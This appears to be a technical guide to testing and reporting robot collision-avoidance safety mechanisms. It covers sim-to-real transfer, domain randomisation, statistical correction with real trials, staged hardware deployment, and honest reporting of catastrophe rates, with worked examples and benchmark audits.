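*LEAP-CBF* (2026) tested a simpler case, in which a small drone turned at random towards a four-legged robot but didn't learn from the robot's behaviour. In training, the drone had always kept a constant heading and speed. When the drone turned into the robot's path, the robot collided with it under an older type of mechanism but avoided it under the new one.

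Finally, the simulator may define a collision differently than the people in the building would. Many simulators treat a robot as a circle. If one leg or a carried box sticks out of the circle, the robot can hit a chair in a run that the simulator would score as collision-free. The simulator can also count a harmless touch of a curtain as a catastrophe.

### Randomising the physics

When nobody has measured the real physics, designers usually use *domain randomisation*. They train the policy in many simulations, drawing friction, mass, motor strength and other properties at random from ranges that they hope include the real values. A tester can randomise the physics of the test rooms in the same way.

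Averaging over the range can hide a dangerous setting. Suppose the limit is collisions in 2% of episodes. The robot never collides on nine of ten simulated floors but collides in 15% of episodes on the tenth. The average of 1.5% meets the limit, but in a building whose floors resemble the tenth, the robot would collide more than seven times as often as the limit permits.

In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) found this kind of failure on two physical robots, a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. They trained policies only in simulation, with a limit on the average cost, and ran five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1. Policies trained with domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots.

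The paper explains the gap with an upper bound:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL ÷ (1 − γ) × average distance between simulated and real next states

γ is the discount factor from the first section, and L measures how much a small change in the state can affect future cost. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ ÷ (1 − γ) is 99. A simulator that is slightly wrong at each step can therefore underestimate the total cost considerably, because each error also affects later steps.

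Nobody can calculate this bound without data from the real robot, so SPiDR, the paper's training method, uses a substitute. At each step, it tries the same action in several simulators with different physics and measures how much the predicted next states vary. It adds this variance, multiplied by a constant, to the cost. The policy then learns to avoid situations where the outcome depends heavily on unknown physics, such as a sharp turn at speed.

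Policies trained this way stayed within the limit on both robots. The Go1 completed all its trials without falling, compared with about 12% under another method with default settings. The car did better at its task than with plain domain randomisation because it drove more slowly and overshot its target less often.

The paper also proves that its policies are safe on the real robot, but only if the added penalty is at least as large as the effect of the true mismatch. Disagreement between simulators can't reveal an effect that all of them lack. If none of them models a loose carpet, they will all predict the same next state on it, and the penalty will be close to zero. There is some evidence that the method still helps in such cases. In a simulated car test whose environment included effects missing from the training simulator, SPiDR was the only one of four methods to meet the limit. This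 may be because slower driving is safer under many kinds of error.

SPiDR trains a policy and doesn't check actions while the robot runs, so these results don't show how well a blocker or a shield works. They do show that a good average safety result over randomised physics is weak evidence that a real robot will be safe. A tester should report the catastrophe rate separately for each range of friction and braking, and compare the highest rate with the limit. Running the same action in several simulators is also an easy way to find the rooms where a hardware trial would be most informative.

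### One mechanism from generated rooms to real ones

Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, followed a safety mechanism all the way from generated rooms to real ones. Their robot has two policies. The task policy heads for the goal, and the backup policy only tries to keep away from obstacles. A network estimates the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it takes the proposed action and then moves as safely as possible. In the notation used earlier, where g(s) is the margin in state *s* and a negative margin means failure, the network learns to approximate

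m(s, a) = min{g(s), max m(s′, a′)}

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If m falls below a threshold, the backup policy takes over for that step. Because every step provides a distance, the network can learn from near misses as well as collisions. This approach reduced violations during fine-tuning by 4% to 77% compared with earlier safe-learning methods, depending on the setting.

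Hsu and colleagues first trained the policies in 500 simulated rooms with randomly arranged furniture and slightly varied camera angles. They then fine-tuned the policies in 1,000 rooms that were more realistic, a stage they call "Lab" and compare to a test track for self-driving cars. Most university groups can't train robots in hundreds of physical rooms, so the Lab stage was also simulated.

The guarantee comes from the Lab stage. At the start of each episode, the robot draws a random vector that influences which route it takes, so the trained system is really a family of policies. Fine-tuning changes the distribution of these vectors from P₀ to P and leaves the networks' weights alone. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of *N* Lab rooms,

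expected score in new rooms ≥ average score in the Lab rooms − √((KL(P, P₀) + ln(2√N ÷ δ)) ÷ 2N)

The score is the share of episodes without a collision, or the share that reach the goal safely. KL measures how far fine-tuning moved the distribution, so a family that adapted closely to the particular Lab rooms gets a weaker guarantee. At δ = 1%, the formula subtracts about 19 percentage points for 100 rooms and 7 for 1,000, even if fine-tuning changed nothing. The published bounds use a slightly tighter version. This theorem doesn't require a convex problem, unlike the earlier one for sampled scenarios.

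In the physical test, a four-legged robot with a camera crossed ten indoor spaces at Princeton University three times with each method, making 30 trials per method. The comparison included a policy family trained without a safety mechanism and SQRL, an earlier method that rejects risky actions and draws new ones.

| | Guaranteed minimum | New simulated rooms | Real spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup policy: no collision | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% (26 of 30) |
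| Backup policy: goal reached | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% (23 of 30) |
| SQRL: no collision | None | 71.3% | 66.7% (20 of 30) |
| No mechanism: no collision | 30.4% | 36.7% | 43.3% (13 of 30) |

The robot with the backup policy collided in four of 30 trials and left three unfinished. If the trials were independent, the interval for the collision rate would be about 4% to 31%. The true uncertainty is larger because each room was used for three trials. The results are consistent with the guaranteed minimum of 70.8%, but there are too few trials to confirm it. A goal counted as reached if the robot's own position estimate placed it there, and that estimate was not always exactly right.

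The guarantee assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. If the Lab is simulated, its images and robot movements must also match reality. To make this plausible, Hsu and colleagues used realistic furniture models, matched the simulated robot's movements and camera to the real ones, and picked real spaces that resembled the Lab rooms in furniture and difficulty. But the ten spaces were not a random sample from any distribution. The researchers argue that the certificate is still useful if the distribution shifts slightly. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't quantify the protection left after a shift. Even without a shift, the guarantee allows a collision in 29% of episodes.

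### Checking a simulated failure on hardware

A failure found in simulation is worth checking on the real robot, partly because the check takes few trials. Suppose a search finds a room where the simulated robot collides in half its attempts. If the real robot collides as often in a copy of that room, five attempts will show at least one collision 97% of the time. Measuring an overall collision rate of 0.05% would take thousands of attempts.

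Some weaknesses seen in simulation also appear on real robots. Hsu and colleagues found in simulation that a large safety margin could keep the robot from reaching its goal. In one case, the backup policy steered the robot away from the target and into a tight spot by a wall, which it failed to escape. On hardware, the backup policy kept turning the robot away from the middle of one room, and the robot didn't complete any of its three attempts there. With half the margin, it reached the goal.

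If a simulated failure doesn't appear on hardware, the tester should find out why before dismissing it. The simulator may have a bug, or the physical room may be a few centimetres wider than the simulated one. Finding no failures in simulation is less informative than finding one, because the tests can't include hazards that the generator doesn't produce, such as glass doors.

### When comparisons carry over

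Comparisons between mechanisms may hold on hardware even where the rates don't, because a simulator error can affect both mechanisms alike. The three methods tested at Princeton ranked in the same order in simulation and in reality. The difference between the backup policy and the family without a mechanism (4 collisions against 17) is hard to explain by chance. The difference between the backup policy and SQRL (4 against 10) is less certain, since two equally safe methods would differ by at least this much about one time in eight.

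More recent hardware tests support the same conclusion, also with few trials. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested each method on a ground robot in ten random obstacle layouts. The best planner without a separate safety mechanism succeeded in seven layouts and planners based on geometry succeeded in at most four, which matches their order in simulation. But two equally good planners would differ by three or more successes in ten about 37% of the time. In a recording from the physical tests, the learned safety value occasionally fell slightly below zero, possibly because of sensor noise or model error, but an extra buffer around obstacles prevented a collision.

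*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tested a safety filter on a physical robot. The filter relied only on a colour camera and was trained entirely in simulation. The tests ran for 180 episodes, ten for each combination of policy, environment and filter setting. As in simulation, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision. It also occasionally caused more timeouts, because it slowed the robot in crowded areas. The tests compared the same policy with and without the filter, which is the kind of comparison most likely to carry over from simulation to a real robot, since the policy's own weaknesses affect both sides.

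In the SPiDR experiments, policies from both training methods met the safety limit in simulation, so a tester would not have predicted the difference on hardware from that result alone.

An error can also reverse a ranking if it affects one mechanism more than the other. Suppose mechanism A starts braking 0.6 metres from an obstacle and mechanism B at 1.1 metres. On the simulated dry floor, both prevent every collision, and A looks better because B stops the robot in front of many doorways it could have crossed. On the wet floor, where the robot needs a metre to stop, only B prevents the collision. A ranking is therefore more convincing if it stays the same across the whole range of simulated physics, delays and sensor errors.

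In the BARN Challenge, a robot navigation contest that began in 2022, teams first steer a wheeled robot through generated obstacle courses in simulation. The organisers then invite the best teams to physical courses at a robotics conference, where the fastest robot to reach the goal without a collision wins. Five teams took part in simulation in the first contest, and three competed on the physical courses. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022) concluded that the task was "far from being a solved problem". In the second year, ten teams entered and six went on to compete on three physical courses. The 2023 report of the same title described progress, but noted that teams still needed a lot of fine-tuning on site. In the third contest, six teams took part in simulation and the organisers invited four to the physical courses, according to the 2024 report.

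Teams tuned their systems on site, so the robots on the physical courses were not quite the same systems that had qualified in simulation. The contest also can't show whether simulation ranks teams correctly overall, because the teams that did badly in simulation never tried the physical courses. A tester who wants to check a simulated ranking should include at least one low-ranked mechanism in the hardware tests, provided that its failures can't hurt anyone.

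### Correcting the simulated rate with real trials

To estimate the real rate itself, the tester needs real trials, but simulation can reduce their number. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run the same cases in simulation and reality and use the average difference to correct the simulated result. Their method, SureSim, applies *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements:

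corrected rate = simulated rate over all cases + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

For each of the *n* paired cases, yᵢ is 1 if the real robot collided and 0 otherwise, and fᵢ is defined the same way for the simulated robot.

Suppose the simulated robot collides in 9 of 1,000 rooms, or 0.9%. The tester builds physical copies of 50 of these rooms, chosen at random. The real robot collides in 3 of these 50 rooms and the simulated robot in 1. The average difference is (3 − 1) ÷ 50, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 0.9% + 4% = 4.9%.

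The 50 real trials largely determine how precise this estimate is. If the room with the simulated collision is also one of the three with a real collision, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points. Simulating a million rooms instead of 1,000 would hardly reduce that error. The real trials alone would give a rate of 6% with a standard error of about 3.4 points, so adding the simulations makes the estimate slightly more precise.

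If the simulated collision happened in a different room from the three real ones, the corrected rate is still 4.9%, but its standard error is about 4.0 points. The tester would then have done better to ignore the simulation. Simulation helps only if the differences yᵢ − fᵢ vary less than the real outcomes yᵢ, so the simulated robot must fail in mostly the same rooms as the real one.

These standard errors are rough because they are based on so few collisions. SureSim calculates its intervals with a method that is valid for any number of trials if the scores have fixed limits. If none of the 50 pairs includes a collision, the standard error of the correction is zero, and the tester should instead use the zero-failure bound for the real trials.

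Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made 3D models of them from single photographs. The scores included partial credit, such as for a successful grasp followed by a failed release. With 60 objects tested both on the robot and in simulation, and up to 700 more tested only in simulation, SureSim reduced the average width of the 90% interval for one policy from 0.187 to 0.16. Without simulation, an interval that narrow would have required real trials with roughly 80 objects, so SureSim saved over 25% of the hardware trials.

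The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for that policy. For π0, the predecessor of π0.5, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving a little over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. The simulated scores had correctly shown which position was hardest, but they couldn't be used to predict which objects would cause trouble in the other three.

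To get even these correlations, the researchers tuned the simulator's lighting, used the same random seeds in both settings, and averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly shifted starting positions. A safety test may benefit less from these steps, because a collision is a rare yes-or-no event that a small difference in position can decide. Testers can try a graded score instead, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, but the corrected average is then a distance rather than a catastrophe rate.

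SureSim also draws its cases from the real world and then copies them into the simulator. The example with 50 rooms started in the simulator instead, so the corrected 4.9% applies to physical copies of the generator's rooms. It would still be wrong for a building where narrow gaps are more common than in those rooms. To estimate the rate for that building, the tester should sample its rooms, scan them into the simulator, and choose the paired trials from those scanned rooms.

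### From the simulator to limited use

A tester can introduce a real robot in stages, each replacing one more part of the simulation with its real counterpart. In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, the robot's own computer runs the policy and the mechanism in real time while a simulator supplies the surroundings. The tester should choose numbers for the limits below before the first stage begins.

| Stage | What is real | What stops it |
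|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only the software | The upper bound on the catastrophe rate exceeds the limit for any realistic physics setting, or a search finds a failure nobody can explain |
| Hardware in the loop | The robot's computer and, if possible, its sensors and motor controllers | A command arrives later than the safety margin allows, or a decision differs from the simulated one without a known reason |
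| Supervised trials | The whole robot, among soft obstacles and with a person at a stop button | A catastrophe, a stop by the supervisor that prevented one, or braking or sensor errors outside the simulated range |
| Limited use | The robot, the building and the people in it, at reduced speed | A catastrophe, an unsafe fallback, or conditions that no earlier stage covered |

The slowest decision times matter more than the average. A robot that makes ten decisions per second makes 36,000 per hour. If one in 10,000 is late, about 3.6 are late each hour, and the tester must assume that one will eventually coincide with an obstacle. The mechanism therefore needs a larger margin, or the robot needs a separate circuit that brakes when no command arrives in time.

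If the supervisor of a trial stops the robot before the mechanism would have acted, the trial does not show whether the mechanism would have worked. Foam pillars and low speeds let the supervisor wait longer. Marking a line on the floor also helps, if the supervisor agrees to press the stop button only when the robot crosses it or a person is at risk. Each press should count as a catastrophe unless the recording shows that the robot was already stopping in time.

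The zero-failure bound requires about 300 supervised trials without a catastrophe to support a catastrophe rate below 1%. These take 15 hours at three minutes each. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 such trials, or 1,500 hours, which is rarely practical. It therefore makes sense to reduce the harm of a collision as well as its probability during limited use. Halving the robot's speed cuts both its kinetic energy and its braking distance to a quarter.

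After a catastrophe on hardware, the tester should try to reproduce it in the simulator by adding the missing hazard to the generator. If that works, the team can repair the mechanism and repeat the earlier stages with new rooms. The count of clean trials restarts from zero, because the old trials tested a different mechanism. If the simulator can't reproduce the failure, its catastrophe rate doesn't cover that hazard, and the team has to test the repair on hardware or keep the robot away from the hazard.

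The team may also need to stop limited use when there has been no collision. In the example with 1,000 rooms, the mechanism blocked about 3% of the proposed actions. If it blocks 9% in the real building, the robot is probably encountering situations that were rare in the test, or its sensors are detecting obstacles that aren't there. Either is a reason to pause and examine the recordings. Moving the robot to a second building changes the mix of rooms again, so the team should survey that building and recalculate the expected rate first.

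## How to report the results

People read a test report to make a decision, such as whether to let the robot into a building or reuse the blocker in another project. The report should therefore begin with the claim the test supports and then give the details a reader needs to check it.

### Four strengths of claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It worked in these environments | The outcome in each listed room, with the mechanism on and off | Every other room |
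| It works across this generator's distribution | Randomly drawn rooms that played no part in training or tuning, an interval, and several training runs if the claim concerns the training method | Rooms that the generator produces rarely or never |
| It withstands these named shifts | A separate test for each shift, with its own rate and interval, and the unshifted rate beside it | Other shifts, and combinations of the named ones |
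| It lowers risk on this robot in this setting | Trials of the physical robot in spaces sampled from that setting, a comparison without the mechanism, and a count of the supervisor's stops | Other robots, buildings and tasks |

As earlier sections explained, testing in more rooms from the same generator can't turn the second claim into the third or fourth. The report also has to count what the claim is about. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, says that for claims about unseen objects, what matters is how many objects the robot handled, not how many attempts it made.

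### A template

1. The claim and its scope, including the robot, the generator and the setting.
2. The safety mechanism and its fallback action: what the mechanism observes, when it refuses an action, and what the robot does then.
3. The definition of catastrophe, when the team fixed it, and how timeouts, retries and human help count.
4. The generator's version, the range and distribution of each parameter, and the number of rejected environments with the reasons.
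5. The splits: which environments the team used for training, tuning and testing.
6. The numbers of environments, episodes per environment and training runs.
7. The tuning: on which data, how many versions the team tried, and whether the rival methods got the same effort.
8. The results with intervals, with the mechanism on and off, including task success.
9. Every catastrophe, described individually or grouped by cause.
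10. What the team did not test.

Several of these items also appear in general guidance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a tutorial for engineers and computer scientists, includes the tuning procedure in its minimum requirements and calls for applying it to the rival methods too. Gao and colleagues explain that the definition of success should address retries, because a robot that succeeds in 90% of tasks after several attempts differs from one that succeeds in 90% at the first attempt.

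*RoboSeed* (2026), an evaluation of robot policies, has a format worth copying for the last item. One of its tables has a row for each kind of evidence, with one column for what exists and another for what is missing. The missing evidence includes repeated training runs, separate tables of episodes, and videos of failures.

### A model report

This report uses the counts from the invented 1,000-room example. The other details are invented too.

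The robot collided in 9 of 1,000 held-out simulated rooms with its safety mechanism on, and in 120 with it off. It reached the goal in 790 rooms with the mechanism on, and in 850 with it off. These results apply to one trained policy and one blocker in rooms from version 1.4 of the generator.

The blocker is a neural network that receives the robot's speed and distance readings. It blocks an action if it predicts a collision probability above 5%, and the robot then brakes to a stop. Any contact with an obstacle counts as a catastrophe, and the robot times out if it hasn't reached the goal after 100 steps. The team fixed both definitions before the first test.

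Each room has 2 to 12 obstacles and one doorway between 0.6 and 2 metres wide, with all values equally likely. Only the robot moves, it always brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and its distance readings are wrong by up to 5 centimetres. The team removed 23 rooms from the main test, 6 because the robot started too close to an obstacle to avoid it and 17 because there was no route to the goal. The team tested the robot in those 17 rooms separately and saw no collisions.

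The policy and the blocker each come from a single training run on 10,000 other rooms. The team chose the blocker's threshold from five candidates on 2,000 development rooms. It then ran the test once, with one episode per room and setting.

| | Mechanism off | Mechanism on | Robot that never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 120 (10% to 14%) | 9 (0.4% to 1.7%) | 0 |
| Timeouts | 30 (2% to 4%) | 201 (18% to 23%) | 1,000 |
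| Goals | 850 (83% to 87%) | 790 (76% to 81%) | 0 |
| Collisions in the 70 rooms with a doorway under 0.7 metres | 22 (21% to 44%) | 6 (3% to 18%) | 0 |
| Collisions in the other 930 rooms | 98 (9% to 13%) | 3 (0.07% to 0.9%) | 0 |

The brackets contain 95% exact binomial intervals, which account for the choice of rooms but not for differences between training runs. The mechanism blocked 491 of 500 dangerous actions and 990 of 49,500 safe ones.

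In six of the nine collisions, the robot hit the frame of a doorway narrower than 0.7 metres. In the other three, it hit a pillar. One of these pillars was partly hidden behind another until the robot was too close to stop. In the other two pillar collisions, the mechanism blocked a safe turn around the pillar and then allowed a later turn that was too tight. The robot had crossed both rooms safely with the mechanism off.

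The test does not show how a retrained blocker would perform. It included no people, moving objects, stairs, glass, wet floors or delayed commands, and no physical robot. Only 70 rooms had a narrow doorway, so the collision rate there is very uncertain. The team did not search for rare failures or let the policy keep learning with the mechanism on.

### The same data in a misleading summary

A press release about this test might read: "The mechanism blocks 98% of dangerous actions and is safe for warehouse use."

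"Blocks 98%" is arithmetically correct, since 491 of 500 is 98.2%. But it leaves out that the mechanism also refused 990 safe actions and that the robot reached its goal in 60 fewer rooms. A fair report includes both figures.

The summary should say "actions that made a collision with a stationary obstacle unavoidable" instead of "dangerous actions", because the test counted no other kind of danger. No room had stairs, for example, so the 500 could not have included a step towards an open stairwell.

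A claim that a robot is safe should include a number, such as its collision rate. The robot collided in 0.9% of rooms. If it crossed 200 such rooms a day, it would collide almost twice a day on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on what it hits and how hard, which the test didn't measure.

Nothing in the test supports the phrase "for warehouse use", because the test included no warehouse, forklifts or people. An accurate replacement would be "in simulated rooms where nothing else moves".

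An accurate summary is only a little longer: "In 1,000 new simulated rooms where nothing else moved, the mechanism reduced collisions from 120 to 9, but the robot reached its goal in 790 rooms instead of 850. Nobody has tested it on a physical robot."

### Other summaries that mislead

A percentage reduction means little without the starting rate. In the example, collisions fell by 92.5%, from 120 to 9 per 1,000 rooms. A second mechanism that cut them from 40 to 3 per 100,000 rooms would achieve the same percentage reduction, but over 100,000 rooms it would prevent 37 collisions, compared with 11,100 for the first. If both mechanisms cause the same number of timeouts, the second may not be worth having.

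A result of "zero violations" is hard to interpret without the number of test episodes. The upper bound on the catastrophe rate is 18% after 15 episodes without a violation and 0.01% after 30,000. A low catastrophe rate is also hard to interpret without the task success rate, because a robot that never moves has the lowest catastrophe rate but completes no tasks.

Reporting only the best training run can hide most of the danger. In the earlier example, five runs had 4, 6, 7, 9 and 54 collisions, so the best run's rate is only a quarter of the average.

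Eckel and colleagues criticise average cost because it does not distinguish rare severe costs from frequent mild ones. For example, an average of 20 over 128 episodes could mean that every episode had a cost of 20, or that four episodes had a cost of 640 each and the others had none.

In their benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 episodes stays below 25. The "Safe%" column in their summary table gives the percentage of the eight tasks in which a method met this limit. They define the term clearly, but "100% safe" copied into a presentation would give the impression that nothing unsafe happened. A report should therefore include the highest cost in a single episode and the share of episodes with nonzero cost.

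### Breakdowns by hazard and difficulty

Unlike an overall rate, a breakdown by hazard lets readers see which hazards the mechanism handles badly, provided it includes how often the robot met each one. Gao and colleagues call these figures exposure counts and consider them necessary for safety claims about rare events. In the example, the breakdown might look like this, where "close" means within half a metre of the hazard with the mechanism off.

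| Hazard | Difficulty | Rooms where the robot came close | Collisions with mechanism on | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door frame | Doorway under 0.7 metres | 60 | 6 | 4% to 21% |
| Door frame | Wider doorway | 850 | 0 | 0% to 0.4% |
| Pillar | 2 to 6 obstacles in the room | 240 | 0 | 0% to 1.5% |
| Pillar | 7 to 12 obstacles in the room | 410 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.1% |

Narrow doorways are clearly worse than wide ones. For pillars, the intervals overlap so much that the table doesn't show whether crowded rooms are more dangerous. The team should choose the groups before the test, because if it tries enough ways of dividing the rooms, some group will look dangerous by chance.

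It is also useful to report the average over the worst few per cent of rooms, known as the *conditional value at risk*. This average adds no information if the team runs only one episode per room and records a yes-or-no outcome. The worst 5% of the 1,000 rooms would then include all nine collisions, and 9 in 50 is just the overall rate multiplied by 20. For the average to be informative, the team has to run several episodes in each room or use a graded measure, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle.

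Even if the robot crosses each room several times, the team will tend to overestimate the collision rate in the worst rooms if it uses the same episodes to find those rooms and to measure their rate. Suppose all 1,000 rooms are equally dangerous, with a 1% chance of a collision in each episode, and the robot crosses each room 20 times. Some rooms will have two or three collisions by chance. The 50 rooms with the most collisions will have an average rate of about 6.8%, although they are no more dangerous than the rest. To avoid this, the team can use ten episodes per room to find the worst rooms and the other ten to measure their collision rate.

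### What audits have found

Most evidence about reporting comes from studies of task success, not safety mechanisms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined comparisons of game-playing agents based on only a few training runs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they found that comparing plain averages from five runs per game makes a useless change look like an improvement more than half the time. Several widely cited improvements disappeared or reversed once they accounted for uncertainty.

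They recommended intervals and the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. This makes comparisons of ordinary performance more stable, but it is the wrong headline figure for safety because it ignores the worst runs. If five runs have 4, 6, 7, 9 and 54 collisions, it drops the 4 and the 54 and gives a collision rate of 0.7%.

In robotics, *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) observed that most studies, especially those with physical robots, relied on the success rate. It recommended describing the experimental conditions and how the robot failed, adding other measures, and analysing the results statistically. A year later, Badithela and colleagues wrote that most studies still reported success rates from a small number of physical trials, such as 20 to 40. Even 40 trials without a collision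 are compatible with a collision rate of 7%.

The most detailed recent audit is *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which examined five benchmarks for robot arms, including LIBERO, for which 79 papers reported results in March 2026 alone. It checked whether the published averages were enough to prove that each claimed improvement on the previous best score was statistically significant.

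| Benchmark | Share of claimed improvements that are provably significant |
|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

Many of the improvements on LIBERO are inconclusive because the papers published only averages, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that 80% of them were due to chance. As in the earlier comparison of two safety mechanisms in the same rooms, whether an improvement is conclusive also depends on whether both methods fail in the same cases. Only a list of the outcomes in each case can show this. Jiang and colleagues want benchmarks with fixed test sets to require such lists.

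They also trained a small network that could not read instructions and received only a number for each task. It came within one percentage point of the best published score on three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a robot understands instructions, even if the score is precise.

Large evaluation projects leave out important details too. RoboArena compares policies on real robots at seven institutions, but according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, it reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The Colosseum benchmark has hundreds of test sets but uses a single training run for each method.

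Some recent papers report results more carefully. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that two modified policies scored 90.9% and 91.5% on LIBERO, compared with 87.9% for the original, but that the differences were not statistically significant and probably came from random fluctuations. This doesn't prove that the policies are equally good, since a larger test might find a difference.

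Some papers explain what their error bars cover. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran three random seeds on the same test cases and warns readers not to treat the spread across seeds as a confidence interval for new cases. He and colleagues studied robot policies that switch to a specialist in difficult cases. They ran each policy 6,000 times from 2,000 starting scenes and based their intervals on the scenes. They also list what the intervals exclude, such as differences between training runs and the choice of threshold.

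None of these audits was specifically about blockers or shields, so they don't show how common the same faults are in safety tests. The consequences would probably be worse in safety tests, because catastrophes are rarer than ordinary failures and a small test is more likely to miss them.

### What to release

Other people can repeat a test only if they have all its parts. Jiang and colleagues could rerun only a few policies in some of their checks, because most research groups had not released both the trained network and the script that produced the published scores. For a safety test, the team should release:

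- the code of the generator, the simulator settings and the evaluation script
- the trained policy and blocker, including the threshold and the fallback
- the environment seeds and the finished rooms
- a table with the outcome of every episode, with the mechanism on and off
- a recording of every catastrophe

The recording should contain the robot's state, the proposed actions and the mechanism's decisions at each step. A video alone doesn't show whether the mechanism missed the danger or detected it too late. Seeds can't replace recordings, because the same seed doesn't always reproduce the same episode. Jiang and colleagues found small differences between repeated runs of the same policy.

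Publishing the test seeds lets others check the result, but it also lets the next team tune its mechanism to the rooms those seeds generate. To measure how much this matters for task success, Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions for LIBERO from the original generator and tested three policies on them. The success rates changed by at most 0.62 percentage points, no more than the noise between runs, so years of public test cases had apparently done little harm there.

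On the CALVIN benchmark, the narrowness of the test generator affected scores much more than the choice of task sequences. Policies attempt chains of five tasks, and the blocks on the table start in varied poses in training but always in the same poses in the test. When Jiang and colleagues varied the test poses within the training range, one policy's average number of completed tasks fell from 4.17 to 3.14. New task sequences from the official generator, with the block poses unchanged, changed the averages by at most 0.11.

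These results are reassuring about public seeds for success rates, but less so for catastrophe rates. A change of 0.62 points is negligible for a policy that succeeds in 97% of cases, but it would be about two thirds of the collision rate for a robot that collides in 0.9% of rooms. A team could also remove nine known collisions with a few adjustments that don't help in any other room.

The best solution is probably to use both public and new seeds. The team finishes developing its mechanism with public rooms, then publishes a checksum of the policy, the blocker and the threshold so that any later change is detectable. Someone outside the team then picks new seeds, and the team runs the test once and publishes the seeds with the results. This prevents the team from tuning the mechanism to the test rooms and lets anyone repeat the test. The team should announce the test before it starts, because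 otherwise it could hide a bad result and try again with other seeds.
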